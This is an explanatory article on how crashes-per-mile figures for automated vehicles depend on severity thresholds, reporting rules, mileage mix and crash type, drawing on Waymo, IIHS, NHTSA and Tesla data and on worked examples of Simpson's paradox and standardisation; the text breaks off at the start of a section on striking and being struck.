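# Crashes per mile as a safety measure for automated vehicles, and what it hides about crash type and road setting

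## What does a crash rate per mile count?

Automated vehicles are cars in which software does some or all of the driving. A few companies run them as driverless taxis in American cities, and many cars on sale to the public can steer and brake themselves while the driver supervises. Regulators, insurers and the companies themselves mostly judge the safety of these vehicles by their crash rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a stated kind divided by the miles the fleet drove. Researchers usually report it per million miles and compare it with the crash rate of human drivers, called the human benchmark.

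Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, writes in the notes to its public safety data that the comparison "boils down to 4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated fleet, and the same for human drivers. Most of the argument is over what those counts include. A single average can also hide a higher rate of hitting cyclists, or the fact that a fleet keeps to easy roads, but these problems are hard to see until it is clear what the average contains.

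### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter here. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopts the SAE definitions. A Level 2 system can control steering and speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged". Tesla's FSD (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, also called supervised driver assistance. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a limited set of places and conditions, and anyone inside is a passenger. When a Level 4 car travels with no human driver in it, this is called driverless operation, or "rider-only" by Waymo.

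Crash rates for supervised and driverless cars measure different things. A supervised car's record reflects both the software and the person watching it, and a good record may owe a lot to people who took over in time. Supervision also has its own risks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust these systems too much.

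Companies also test Level 4 systems with an employee on board, ready to step in, which is an in-between case. NHTSA's order classes a prototype as an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator is present, so crashes of robotaxis with and without an operator go on the same list. Anyone counting "robotaxi crashes" from that list has to separate the two by hand.

### Cars, crashes and miles

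If two human-driven cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. It is also two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles. If an automated car drives 100 miles and collides with somebody outside its fleet, its operator records one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the 0.5 makes the automated car look twice as dangerous as the human-driven cars, although every car had one crash in 100 miles.

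Waymo uses this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles, and the gap in real data is nearly as large. In 2022 US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles travelled (VMT, the total distance a group of vehicles covers). That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Official summaries tend to give the number of crashes, so the wrong benchmark is easier to find.

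A third option is to count injured people per mile. This has some appeal as a measure of total harm, but the rate falls as a fleet grows, even if each car crashes as often as before, because more collisions involve two of the fleet's own cars. The federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can calculate this rate from them.

The denominator, vehicle miles traveled (VMT), is simpler in principle. For human drivers, public agencies estimate it by area and road type. For automated fleets, the mileage has to come from the companies, and no national rule requires them to publish it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so nearly every careful comparison of driverless cars with human drivers uses Waymo's cars.

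Some sources invert the rate and report miles per crash. The arithmetic is equivalent, but differences in miles per crash can mislead. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices that researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere wrote for studies of this kind. One automated fleet travels 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both fleets travel 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

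### Which events reach the record

A severity threshold is the minimum severity an event must have to be counted. It might be any contact, a certain cost of damage, an injury or an airbag deployment. Crash data for human-driven and automated vehicles start from different thresholds because the crashes are reported in different ways.

Human crashes come from police files. Drivers generally have to report a crash that hurts someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, although the sum varies by state, and plenty of them don't, sometimes to protect their insurance premiums. By NHTSA's estimate, which Waymo cites in its methodology, 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. (An answer further down the same page has 69.7% for property damage, probably a slip for 59.7%.)

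NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain automated-vehicle crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Until mid-2025, operators of automated driving systems had to report almost any contact. Their cars' sensors detect small bumps, and failing to report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so the companies report minor events that a private motorist would soon forget. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its SGO crashes with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

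NHTSA set up the SGO to find defects, and its data are hard to turn into crash rates. NHTSA warns that several entities may report the same crash, with different values. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the press release, began with 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that they described 977 separate incidents. It excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or were not really crashes (a parking-gate arm coming down on the car, for instance). It also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

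The three researchers then read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or belonged to a well-known company. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. They treated every maybe as a yes, which makes the automated cars look worse. As a check, they looked at whether the SGO record mentioned police involvement. It did in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. This supports the sorting, though it remains a judgement made from short and partly redacted accounts.

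The figures below show how much the threshold alone changes one fleet's crash rate. Waymo's cars in driverless operation account for 372 of the 736 crashes, over almost exactly 50 million miles. The first and third rates are Teoh and colleagues' counts divided by their mileage; they reported the other figures themselves.

| What counts as a crash | Waymo vehicles, driverless | Per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
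|---|---|---|---|
| Any SGO crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | no equivalent |
| Police-reportable, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Police-reportable, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 |
| Injury crash | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Both rows cover the same Waymo cars and the same miles. Comparing the first row with the police benchmark of 4.06 would make the cars appear to crash about 80% more often than people do, whereas in the second row they crash 68% less often.

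### What changed in 2025

The third amendment to the SGO took effect on June 16, 2025 and moved the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Operators of automated driving systems must still report a crash within five days if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a "vulnerable road user" (a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else not inside a car or truck) is hit. They report less serious crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

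Under NHTSA's rule, a crash with less than $1,000 of damage still counts if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. A robotaxi that scrapes a pole at walking pace is therefore counted, while one that another driver taps from behind at a red light, causing a few hundred dollars of damage, is not. Reports from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable, and the minor crashes still counted are more likely to be ones in which the automated vehicle hit something than ones in which it was hit.

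Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are only loosely comparable, even when both use the same dollar threshold for reporting. IIHS notes that a minor impact can ruin an expensive sensor and push a robotaxi's damage past $1,000, when an ordinary bumper would need only polishing. Companies also have far stronger reasons to report crashes than drivers do.

The reporting duty is much narrower for supervised driver assistance. Neither property damage, however large, nor a tow is enough on its own to trigger a report. That difference alone will make a Level 2 system look better than a robotaxi in a raw SGO count.

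### One crash every 57,000 miles

Most of these mismatches appeared in one news story in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the count from the federal reports. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. The article compared this with two figures for human drivers: 229,000 miles between minor collisions, from Tesla's safety report, and 500,000 miles between crashes, which it attributed to NHTSA. It concluded that the robotaxis were four times worse than people by the first figure and eight times worse by the second.

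Tesla's figure is 17.5 crashes per million miles, and the two benchmarks are 4.4 and 2. The lower benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, counts only crashes that the police recorded. TechSpot, covering an earlier version of the same comparison, put the human figure at roughly one crash per 200,000 miles, or 5 per million, once unreported crashes are added. That correction alone reduces Tesla's rate from nearly nine times the human rate to three and a half times. The lower benchmark is also much closer to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles than to the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles, so it probably counts each two-car collision once, while the Tesla tally counts every Tesla involved. Counted by vehicle, the police-reported figure is about one per 300,000 miles.

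The crash count also includes very minor crashes. In two of the 14, a Tesla backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph, while in another a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. If the IIHS share of 22% held for Tesla, about three of the 14 would be police-reportable, or about 4 per million miles, and most of the gap with human drivers would disappear. This isn't an estimate of Tesla's true rate, because the 22% comes from other fleets under an older rule that included more minor crashes. Tesla's share could well be higher. Gioino reports that Tesla had redacted all of its crash narratives at the time, so nobody outside the company could identify which crashes were police-reportable. The published figure was therefore too weak to show either that the robotaxis were four times worse than human drivers or that they were no worse.

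The figure was also not for driverless cars alone. Tesla launched the Austin service with human safety monitors in the cars and began to remove them only on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company. The post's count from NHTSA's data, published on November 24, 2026, is the most recent. It lists 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles through September, so their rate was about 12 crashes per million miles, again at the SGO's low threshold.

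Those 43 crashes vary in severity. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, mentions contact with an SUV at 0.40 mph and a pothole at 5 mph, but also a crash at 5 mph that sent someone to hospital. In five of the 43, by Motorhead's reading of the narratives, a remote employee was steering the car at impact, but Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. The order's 30-second rule doesn't settle whether such crashes belong in the software's record.

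On an earnings call in July, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead reported that the driverless fleet crashed three times a month from May to July. Both accounts can be true because "notable" has no fixed meaning in crash reporting.

### The two main comparisons

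Two sets of figures make a serious attempt to put like beside like. Both concern Waymo in driverless operation.

The larger is Waymo's own safety hub, a public web page with downloadable data, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It deals with the threshold problem by concentrating on outcomes that both kinds of record capture fairly well, namely an injury to anyone involved, an airbag deployment, a serious injury or a death. Waymo takes its own crashes from the SGO and leaves out those where nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, since police data would not count such a vehicle either. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashed vehicles on surface streets (public roads other than freeways, which are divided roads with controlled access) in the same areas, weighted towards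 the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

On that basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the rate was 0.01 against 0.21, a reduction of 95%. Waymo's cars therefore had 841 fewer injury crashes, and 55 fewer serious ones, than would be expected over the same distance at the benchmark rates.

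The injury benchmark includes an upward correction for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Multiplying by 0.68 removes the correction, which lowers the human rate to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it adds eight percentage points to the headline reduction and is based on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. The serious-injury figure has no such correction.

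The second comparison, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, compares 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 with 901,525 human crash involvements over 222 billion miles. The human crashes come from state police records in California, Arizona and Texas, and the mileage comes from the Federal Highway Administration. Both exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. The researchers remove Waymo's trivial crashes instead of adding missing human crashes to the benchmark, as Waymo's hub does. The resulting rates are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

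The rate ratio is the first rate divided by the second. Here it is 0.32, which means that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups crash equally often per mile. The hub's 82% reduction corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.18.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio of 0.32. Crashes are partly luck, so a fleet whose underlying risk never changed could have 58 in one stretch of 50 million miles and 71 in the next. The interval is the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the observed count, and the method used to calculate it is designed to include the true value 95 times in 100. Its width depends almost entirely on the smaller crash count, 64. A standard approximation takes the square root of 1/64 + 1/901,525, which is 0.125, then multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or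 about 1.28. The result closely matches the published limits. The 901,525 human crashes add almost no uncertainty, so a benchmark ten times as large would barely narrow the interval.

Because the whole interval lies below 1, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The same calculation for Tesla's 14 crashes gives a range of about 10 to 30 per million miles, even before any question about thresholds. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because they are so rare that even its mileage is too small to distinguish a real difference from chance.

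A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. It would be just as narrow if the researchers had misjudged which crashes a reasonable person would report, or if the human miles came from harder roads. The agreement between the two comparisons offers some reassurance. Teoh and colleagues find an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to the hub's 82%, even though the underlying rates differ widely (0.28 and 1.49 in the first, 0.67 and 3.77 in the second). The ratio seems more robust than either rate behind it. But the IIHS miles are part of Waymo's 271 million, and both analyses take the mileage from Waymo, so the IIHS analysis is more a check on the method than a new sample of driving.

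The human benchmark in both includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. It describes how people in these places actually drive, so it is the right comparison for asking what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average car. Teoh and colleagues state that a crash rate below this benchmark does not by itself make a deployment "safe", and that their result may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo has not yet entered.

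## How can a lower average hide a higher risk?

A crash rate averages over every road a fleet drove on and every kind of crash it had. So even a carefully matched comparison can favour the fleet overall while the fleet does worse than human drivers on some roads, or hits some groups of people more often. Breaking the rate down by road setting splits both the crashes and the miles, while breaking it down by crash type splits only the crashes, because all types share the same miles.

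The worked examples below use invented numbers for both the fleets and the human drivers.

### Easier roads, worse driving

A fleet's overall crash rate is a weighted mean of its rates in each road setting:

R = sum over all settings i of (share of miles in setting i) × (crash rate in setting i)

The shares add up to 1 and make up the fleet's mileage mix. The formula only rearranges the definition of a crash rate. Multiplying the miles in each setting by the crash rate there gives the number of crashes in that setting, and dividing total crashes by total miles gives R.

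Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on surface streets, and do 40% of their driving on freeways. An automated fleet has 1.2 and 5, and does 90% of its driving on freeways. If each group drives 100 million miles, the invented record looks like this:

| Setting | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | Human rate | Fleet miles (millions) | Fleet crashes | Fleet rate |
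|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | 90 | 108 | 1.2 |
| Surface streets | 60 | 240 | 4.0 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| All roads | 100 | 280 | 2.8 | 100 | 158 | 1.58 |

The fleet's overall crash rate is 44% lower than the human rate, even though its rate is 20% higher on freeways and 25% higher on surface streets. This happens because the fleet drives mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent, while people drive mostly on surface streets. With these same crash rates, the fleet would look better than human drivers only if it did more than about 58% of its driving on freeways. An operator could pass that threshold by opening an airport route, without changing the software.

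Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the effect around 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), it can happen only if the two groups have different mixes. If the fleet and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in each setting, a fleet that was worse in every setting would also be worse overall. The two groups' ranges of rates must also overlap. They do here, because the fleet's freeway rate of 1.2 is below the human street rate of 4.

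The encyclopedia cites simulations that put the chance of a full reversal in randomly generated data at 3% or less. But a difference in mileage mix can mislead even without a reversal. A fleet with the same crash rates as human drivers, 1 on freeways and 4 on other roads, would average 1.3 if it drove 90% of its miles on freeways. It would then appear 54% safer than human drivers, who average 2.8.

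*Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) describes a real reversal from the first weeks of the pandemic. By mid-February 2020, 2.3% of confirmed patients in China had died (1,023 of 44,672). By 9 March, 4.4% had died in Italy (357 of 8,026). Yet Italy had the lower death rate in every ten-year age band from age 10 up, for example 6.4% against 8% for patients in their seventies. (Neither country had recorded a death under 10.) Italy's patients were older. On the paper's counts, 41% of them were 70 or over, compared with 12% in China, so the Italian average gave much more weight to the ages at which the disease is most deadly.

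The closest parallel in road safety concerns older drivers, who appear to crash unusually often per kilometre. This has contributed to calls for tighter licensing. *A Re-Assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk* (Langford, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) describes a survey of 47,502 Dutch drivers that compared people who drove similar distances in a year. In that comparison, most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than younger drivers. The exception was the group who drove very little, about a tenth of the older drivers. They crashed more than younger people who drove equally little, but the difference was small enough to be chance. These findings rely on what drivers reported about themselves.

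Janke (1991), in *Accidents, mileage, and the exaggeration of risk*, offered a likely explanation. People who drive little do most of it on city streets, while people who drive a lot build up their miles on freeways, where crashes per mile are much rarer. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, found a similar effect in US driver deaths. Per mile, men aged 70 and over had 1.73 times the fatal crash risk of men in their sixties, and for women the ratio was 2.08. Adjusting for older people's shorter and slower trips lowered the ratios to 1.09 and 1.22. The researchers inferred city driving from trip length and speed because the travel data did not link crashes to individual driving patterns, and they suspect that frailty explains some of the remaining excess.

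### Standardising the mileage mix

The usual remedy is standardisation, which recomputes both crash rates as if the two groups had the same mileage mix. The analyst can use either group's mix.

Direct standardisation applies the fleet's crash rate on each kind of road to the mix of roads that people drive on. In the example this gives 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.48 crashes per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers, so the fleet's rate is 24% higher. This is the figure to use for estimating the crash rate if the fleet took over the driving that people do now and kept its present rate on each kind of road.

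Indirect standardisation applies the human crash rates to the fleet's mix of roads. People driving 90% of their miles on freeways would have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. The fleet had 1.58, so it crashed 22% more than people would have over the same mix of roads. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe the two methods as having different target populations. Direct standardisation gives a result for the standard group (here human drivers), while indirect standardisation gives one for the group under study (here the fleet).

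The 24% and 22% figures differ because the fleet is worse by a larger percentage on surface streets, which have more weight in the human mix. If the fleet were worse by the same percentage on every type of road, the two methods would give the same result.

Direct standardisation needs a separate crash rate for the fleet in every setting. In the example, the street rate gets 60% of the weight but comes from only 10% of the fleet's miles. Indirect standardisation needs only the fleet's total crashes, its miles by setting and the human crash rate in each setting, so its estimates are steadier for a small fleet. Waymo's safety hub does something similar when it weights the human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

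The indirect method is less suited to ranking several fleets. Suppose two companies run identical software, which has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 4.4 on surface streets. The first company drives 90% of its miles on freeways and averages 0.89 crashes per million miles. Human drivers with the same road mix would average 1.3, so the company's rate is 32% lower. The second drives 10% of its miles on freeways and averages 4.01, which is 8% higher than the 3.7 expected of human drivers with that mix. Both results are correct for the roads each company used, but a ranking based on them would place one company above the other even though their software is identical. Keiding and Clayton report that Yule considered the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all" because its results for different groups are not comparable.

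An analyst can also split the gap between two crude rates into a part due to driving and a part due to roads, using a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. The driving part is the difference between the two crash rates in each setting times the average of the two mileage shares, summed over the two settings. Here that is 0.2 × 0.65 for freeways plus 1 × 0.35 for surface streets, so the fleet's driving added 0.48 crashes per million miles. The roads part is the difference in mileage shares times the average of the two crash rates, summed the same way. It comes to −1.70, the reduction due to the fleet's easier roads. The two parts add up to −1.22, the difference between the crude rates of 1.58 and 2.8.

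None of these methods can correct for a difference that nobody recorded. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a table from 1882 in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard examined the deaths of 341 doctors. Based on the death rates of Danish men of the same age, he would have expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Westergaard then used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside. The expected number rose to 392 because most of the doctors lived in towns, where death rates were higher for everyone. The doctors now looked healthier than their neighbours, but this total still hid a higher death rate among rural doctors, of whom 74 had died against an expected 53.

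Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division stopped changing the result. Road categories are often much too broad to meet that standard. Discussing Tesla's figures for supervised driver assistance in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that "highway" can include both interstates and rural state routes, whose fatality rates may differ by a factor of five or more. Two groups with the same share of "highway" miles could still be driving on very different roads.

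### Fewer crashes, more people hit

Crash types need no weights. Since every type has the same denominator, the total rate is simply the sum of the rates for each type. Here is a second invented example, in crashes per million miles:

| Crash type | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian struck | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Cyclist struck | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| All other crashes | 3.87 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
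| Total | 4.00 | 1.30 | 0.325 |

Total crashes fall by 67.5%, but crashes in which the fleet hits a pedestrian or cyclist double. Over 100 million miles, the fleet has 13 more of those crashes and 283 fewer of other kinds. The overall reduction is close to the 68% that IIHS found for Waymo. The split by crash type is made up and is not evidence about Waymo's cars, but it shows that an overall reduction of that size is weak evidence about the risk to pedestrians.

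The total ratio of fleet to human crash rates is a mean of the ratios for each crash type, weighted by each type's share of human crashes. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up only 3.25% of human crashes in this example. If the fleet hit pedestrians and cyclists ten times as often as human drivers do, its total crash rate would still be 41.5% lower. This isn't Simpson's paradox, because the fleet is better at avoiding most crashes and the total lies between the good results and the bad ones.

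Standardising the mileage mix does not prevent a lower total from hiding a higher risk for one crash type. If both groups drove all their miles on the same streets, their mixes would already match, and standardisation would change none of the figures in the table. The problem remains with several road settings, because the standardised total is still the sum of the standardised rates for pedestrian, cyclist and other crashes, and a large fall in one can outweigh a rise in another. The remedy is to standardise and publish the rate for each crash type separately.

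A mileage mix can also distort the rate for a single crash type. Suppose human drivers hit 0.2 pedestrians per million miles on surface streets, the fleet hits 0.4, and neither hits anyone on freeways. With the mileage mixes from the first example, the overall pedestrian rates are 0.12 for human drivers and 0.04 for the fleet. The fleet appears to hit pedestrians a third as often per mile, even though it hits them twice as often on surface streets. Analysts can see this only if they divide the data by crash type and road setting together.

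Where a company does not publish its mileage, researchers can look at each crash type's share of crashes instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for every company that reports automated driving crashes under the SGO, using a national sample of police-reported crashes for comparison. This method covers fleets that no per-mile study can, but Jang states that shares cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often. In the table above, crashes with pedestrians and cyclists rise from 3.25% to 20% of the total, a sixfold increase in share, although their rate only doubles. If the fleet had hit pedestrians and cyclists at the same rate as human drivers do, their share would still have risen to 11%, because other crashes became rarer.

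### When to divide the data

The overall crash rate is safe to use when both groups have the same mix of mileage across road types and the question is about total crashes. It also correctly shows which group crashes less often if the fleet's rate on its worst roads is lower than the human rate on the best ones, since no mileage mix can reverse that. An insurer setting a fleet's premium needs the overall rate because it measures how often the fleet crashes on the roads it uses, however easy they are.

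A total across crash types measures safety only to the extent that each type is equally bad. Two kinds of bumper damage may be roughly equal, but an injured cyclist is much worse than a scraped door, so there is a strong case for always reporting crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists separately.

The main argument against dividing the data is that small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a fleet hits pedestrians at exactly the human rate of 0.08 per million miles and has driven 25 million miles, so that two strikes are expected. The fleet has about a 14% chance of recording four or more, which would look like a doubled risk, and about the same chance of recording none. Langford and colleagues' survey of older drivers in New Zealand has the same weakness. Those who drove 20 km a week or less had 568 crashes per 10 million km, but only 13 drivers in that group had crashed, and the 95%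 confidence interval ran from 278 to 858.

Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by comparing the fleet with human drivers within each group and then combining the results. Keiding and Clayton describe a test for this, proposed by the statistician William Cochran in 1954, which averages the differences and gives small groups less weight. If a fleet did slightly worse than human drivers in most of ten cities, the combined test could be convincing even if no single city's result was. The test works best when the differences are in the same direction. A fleet that was better in half the cities and worse in the other half could appear no different from human drivers overall.

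Dividing the data also makes false alarms more likely. Five crash types in four cities make 20 comparisons. If the fleet and human drivers were equally safe in all of them, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. An analyst can compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

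Comparisons by road setting and crash type are less reliable if people choose the categories after seeing the crashes. A critic could search through categories until the fleet looked bad in one, such as crashes with cyclists at dusk in one city, and the company could hide that result by merging dusk with daytime. It is better to set the categories in advance. A pattern found later may still be real, but it should be tested on data from new miles.

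Results for small categories also depend on which crashes are counted. When Jang counted crashes with a significant injury, an airbag deployment or any tow, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share. But operators often tow their own cars after crashes with little damage because the system cannot resume driving. When Jang ignored those tows, no reversing crashes remained and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. Jang therefore reports a difference only if it holds under every definition tried, which is a sensible rule for categories this small.

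Some ways of dividing crashes into groups would mislead even with unlimited data, because the groups depend on something the driving changes. Suppose a robotaxi brakes early and turns many 30 mph collisions into 10 mph ones. A study that compared injuries only among crashes at the same speed would leave out much of that benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would therefore miss part of the pill's overall effect.

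Adjusting for road setting is usually safe, because a company's decision to stay out of a difficult district isn't evidence of how well its cars drive. It is less clear whether to adjust for routing. If the software takes a longer route to avoid an awkward left turn, the trip may be safer, but a comparison restricted to the streets it chose would leave out that gain. An analyst should count the gain when comparing whole trips, but not when comparing how people and software handle the same street.

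## Which kinds of crash fall most, and which least?

Waymo's driverless cars have almost no injury crashes in which the car hits a fixed object or runs off the road, but they still have about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would over the same distance.

### Eleven crash types

Waymo's study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. The researchers took the types from existing classifications for human crash data so they could sort police records and Waymo's own reports in the same way.

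Three types depend on who else was in the crash: a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Five cover collisions between cars or trucks, according to how the vehicles were moving:

- intersection, where their paths crossed
- front-to-rear, the ordinary rear-end crash
- lateral, a side contact between vehicles going the same way, as in a bad lane change
- head-on
- backing

A single-vehicle crash involves no other road user. A secondary crash results from an earlier collision, for example when two other cars collide and one is pushed into the Waymo. Everything else goes into "all others".

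Each crash gets only one type, so a classification needs rules for crashes that could fit two. Teoh and colleagues, who did a separate classification for IIHS, counted a crash as a pedestrian crash only if a vehicle touched the pedestrian. Under that rule, if a robotaxi brakes for someone on a crossing and the car behind hits it, the crash is a rear-end crash.

In the Waymo study, intersection crashes accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Those with an injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Single-vehicle and secondary crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent, as were those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Rear-end and lateral crashes did not show a significant reduction. No type was significantly more frequent than for human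 drivers, although 56.7 million miles is too few to rule out an increase in the rarer types.

Waymo's safety hub now covers nearly five times as many miles. The table gives the hub's counts to June 2026 for crashes between motor vehicles and for single-vehicle crashes. "Expected" means the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Crash type | Injury: expected | Injury: Waymo | Change | Airbag: expected | Airbag: Waymo | Change |
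|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | −82% | 23 | 3 | −87% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | −59% | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Head-on | not shown | not shown | – | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| All crashes, including other types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | 437 | 80 | −82% |

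Waymo does not print the totals in the last row, but they can be calculated from its overall percentages and the number of crashes avoided. The injury chart has no bars for head-on or backing crashes. The nine types it does show add up to 989 expected crashes and 167 observed, and subtracting these from the totals leaves about 35 expected and 16 observed. If these are the head-on and backing crashes, they fell by only about half.

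### What "82% fewer" averages

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers (169 of 1,024) but about half of those Waymo's cars had (88 of 183). Excluding rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars had 95 injury crashes against 855 expected, a reduction of 89%. The overall reduction of 82% is an average of this 89% and the 48% reduction in rear-end crashes, weighted by how common each group is among human drivers.

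Those weights vary from place to place. If rear-end crashes made up half of human drivers' injury crashes somewhere, the same two reductions would average 68%, with no change in how the cars drive. Even if Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, the total reduction could not exceed 91% unless its rear-end crashes also fell.

The near-disappearance of single-vehicle crashes is not very surprising, because speeding, drink and distraction cause many of them, and software that keeps to the speed limit removes most of these causes. Part of the drop in injuries could be because an empty robotaxi can hit a pole without hurting anyone. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 54 expected. Allowing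 for chance, a count of zero implies a true rate below about 7% of the human rate.

In intersection crashes, the other driver is often the one who makes the mistake, so Waymo's cars could not have achieved a 96% reduction by avoiding only their own errors. Waymo's simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, gives some support for this. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The road data are better evidence, because the company ran the simulation itself.

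Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang discusses, seems to disagree. The study matched crashes of automated vehicles with human crashes in similar conditions and found the automated vehicles about twice as likely to crash while turning. But its data mixed driverless cars with supervised driver assistance, so the result cannot be attributed to either alone. Jang looked only at driverless cars and found that the share of their crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human crashes.

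The ranking of crash types also depends on severity. Among police-reportable crashes of any severity, Teoh and colleagues found 61% fewer side-impact and angle crashes per mile (23 crashes) and 70% fewer rear-end crashes (19). Rear-end crashes therefore fell more, the reverse of the order in the hub. The IIHS side-impact and angle category is broader than "intersection", which may account for some of the difference. The cars may also brake early enough to turn many injury crashes at intersections into minor ones, which would still count as police-reportable. Better software is unlikely to be the reason, because the IIHS data and the earlier Waymo study cover nearly the same miles.

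### Striking and being struck

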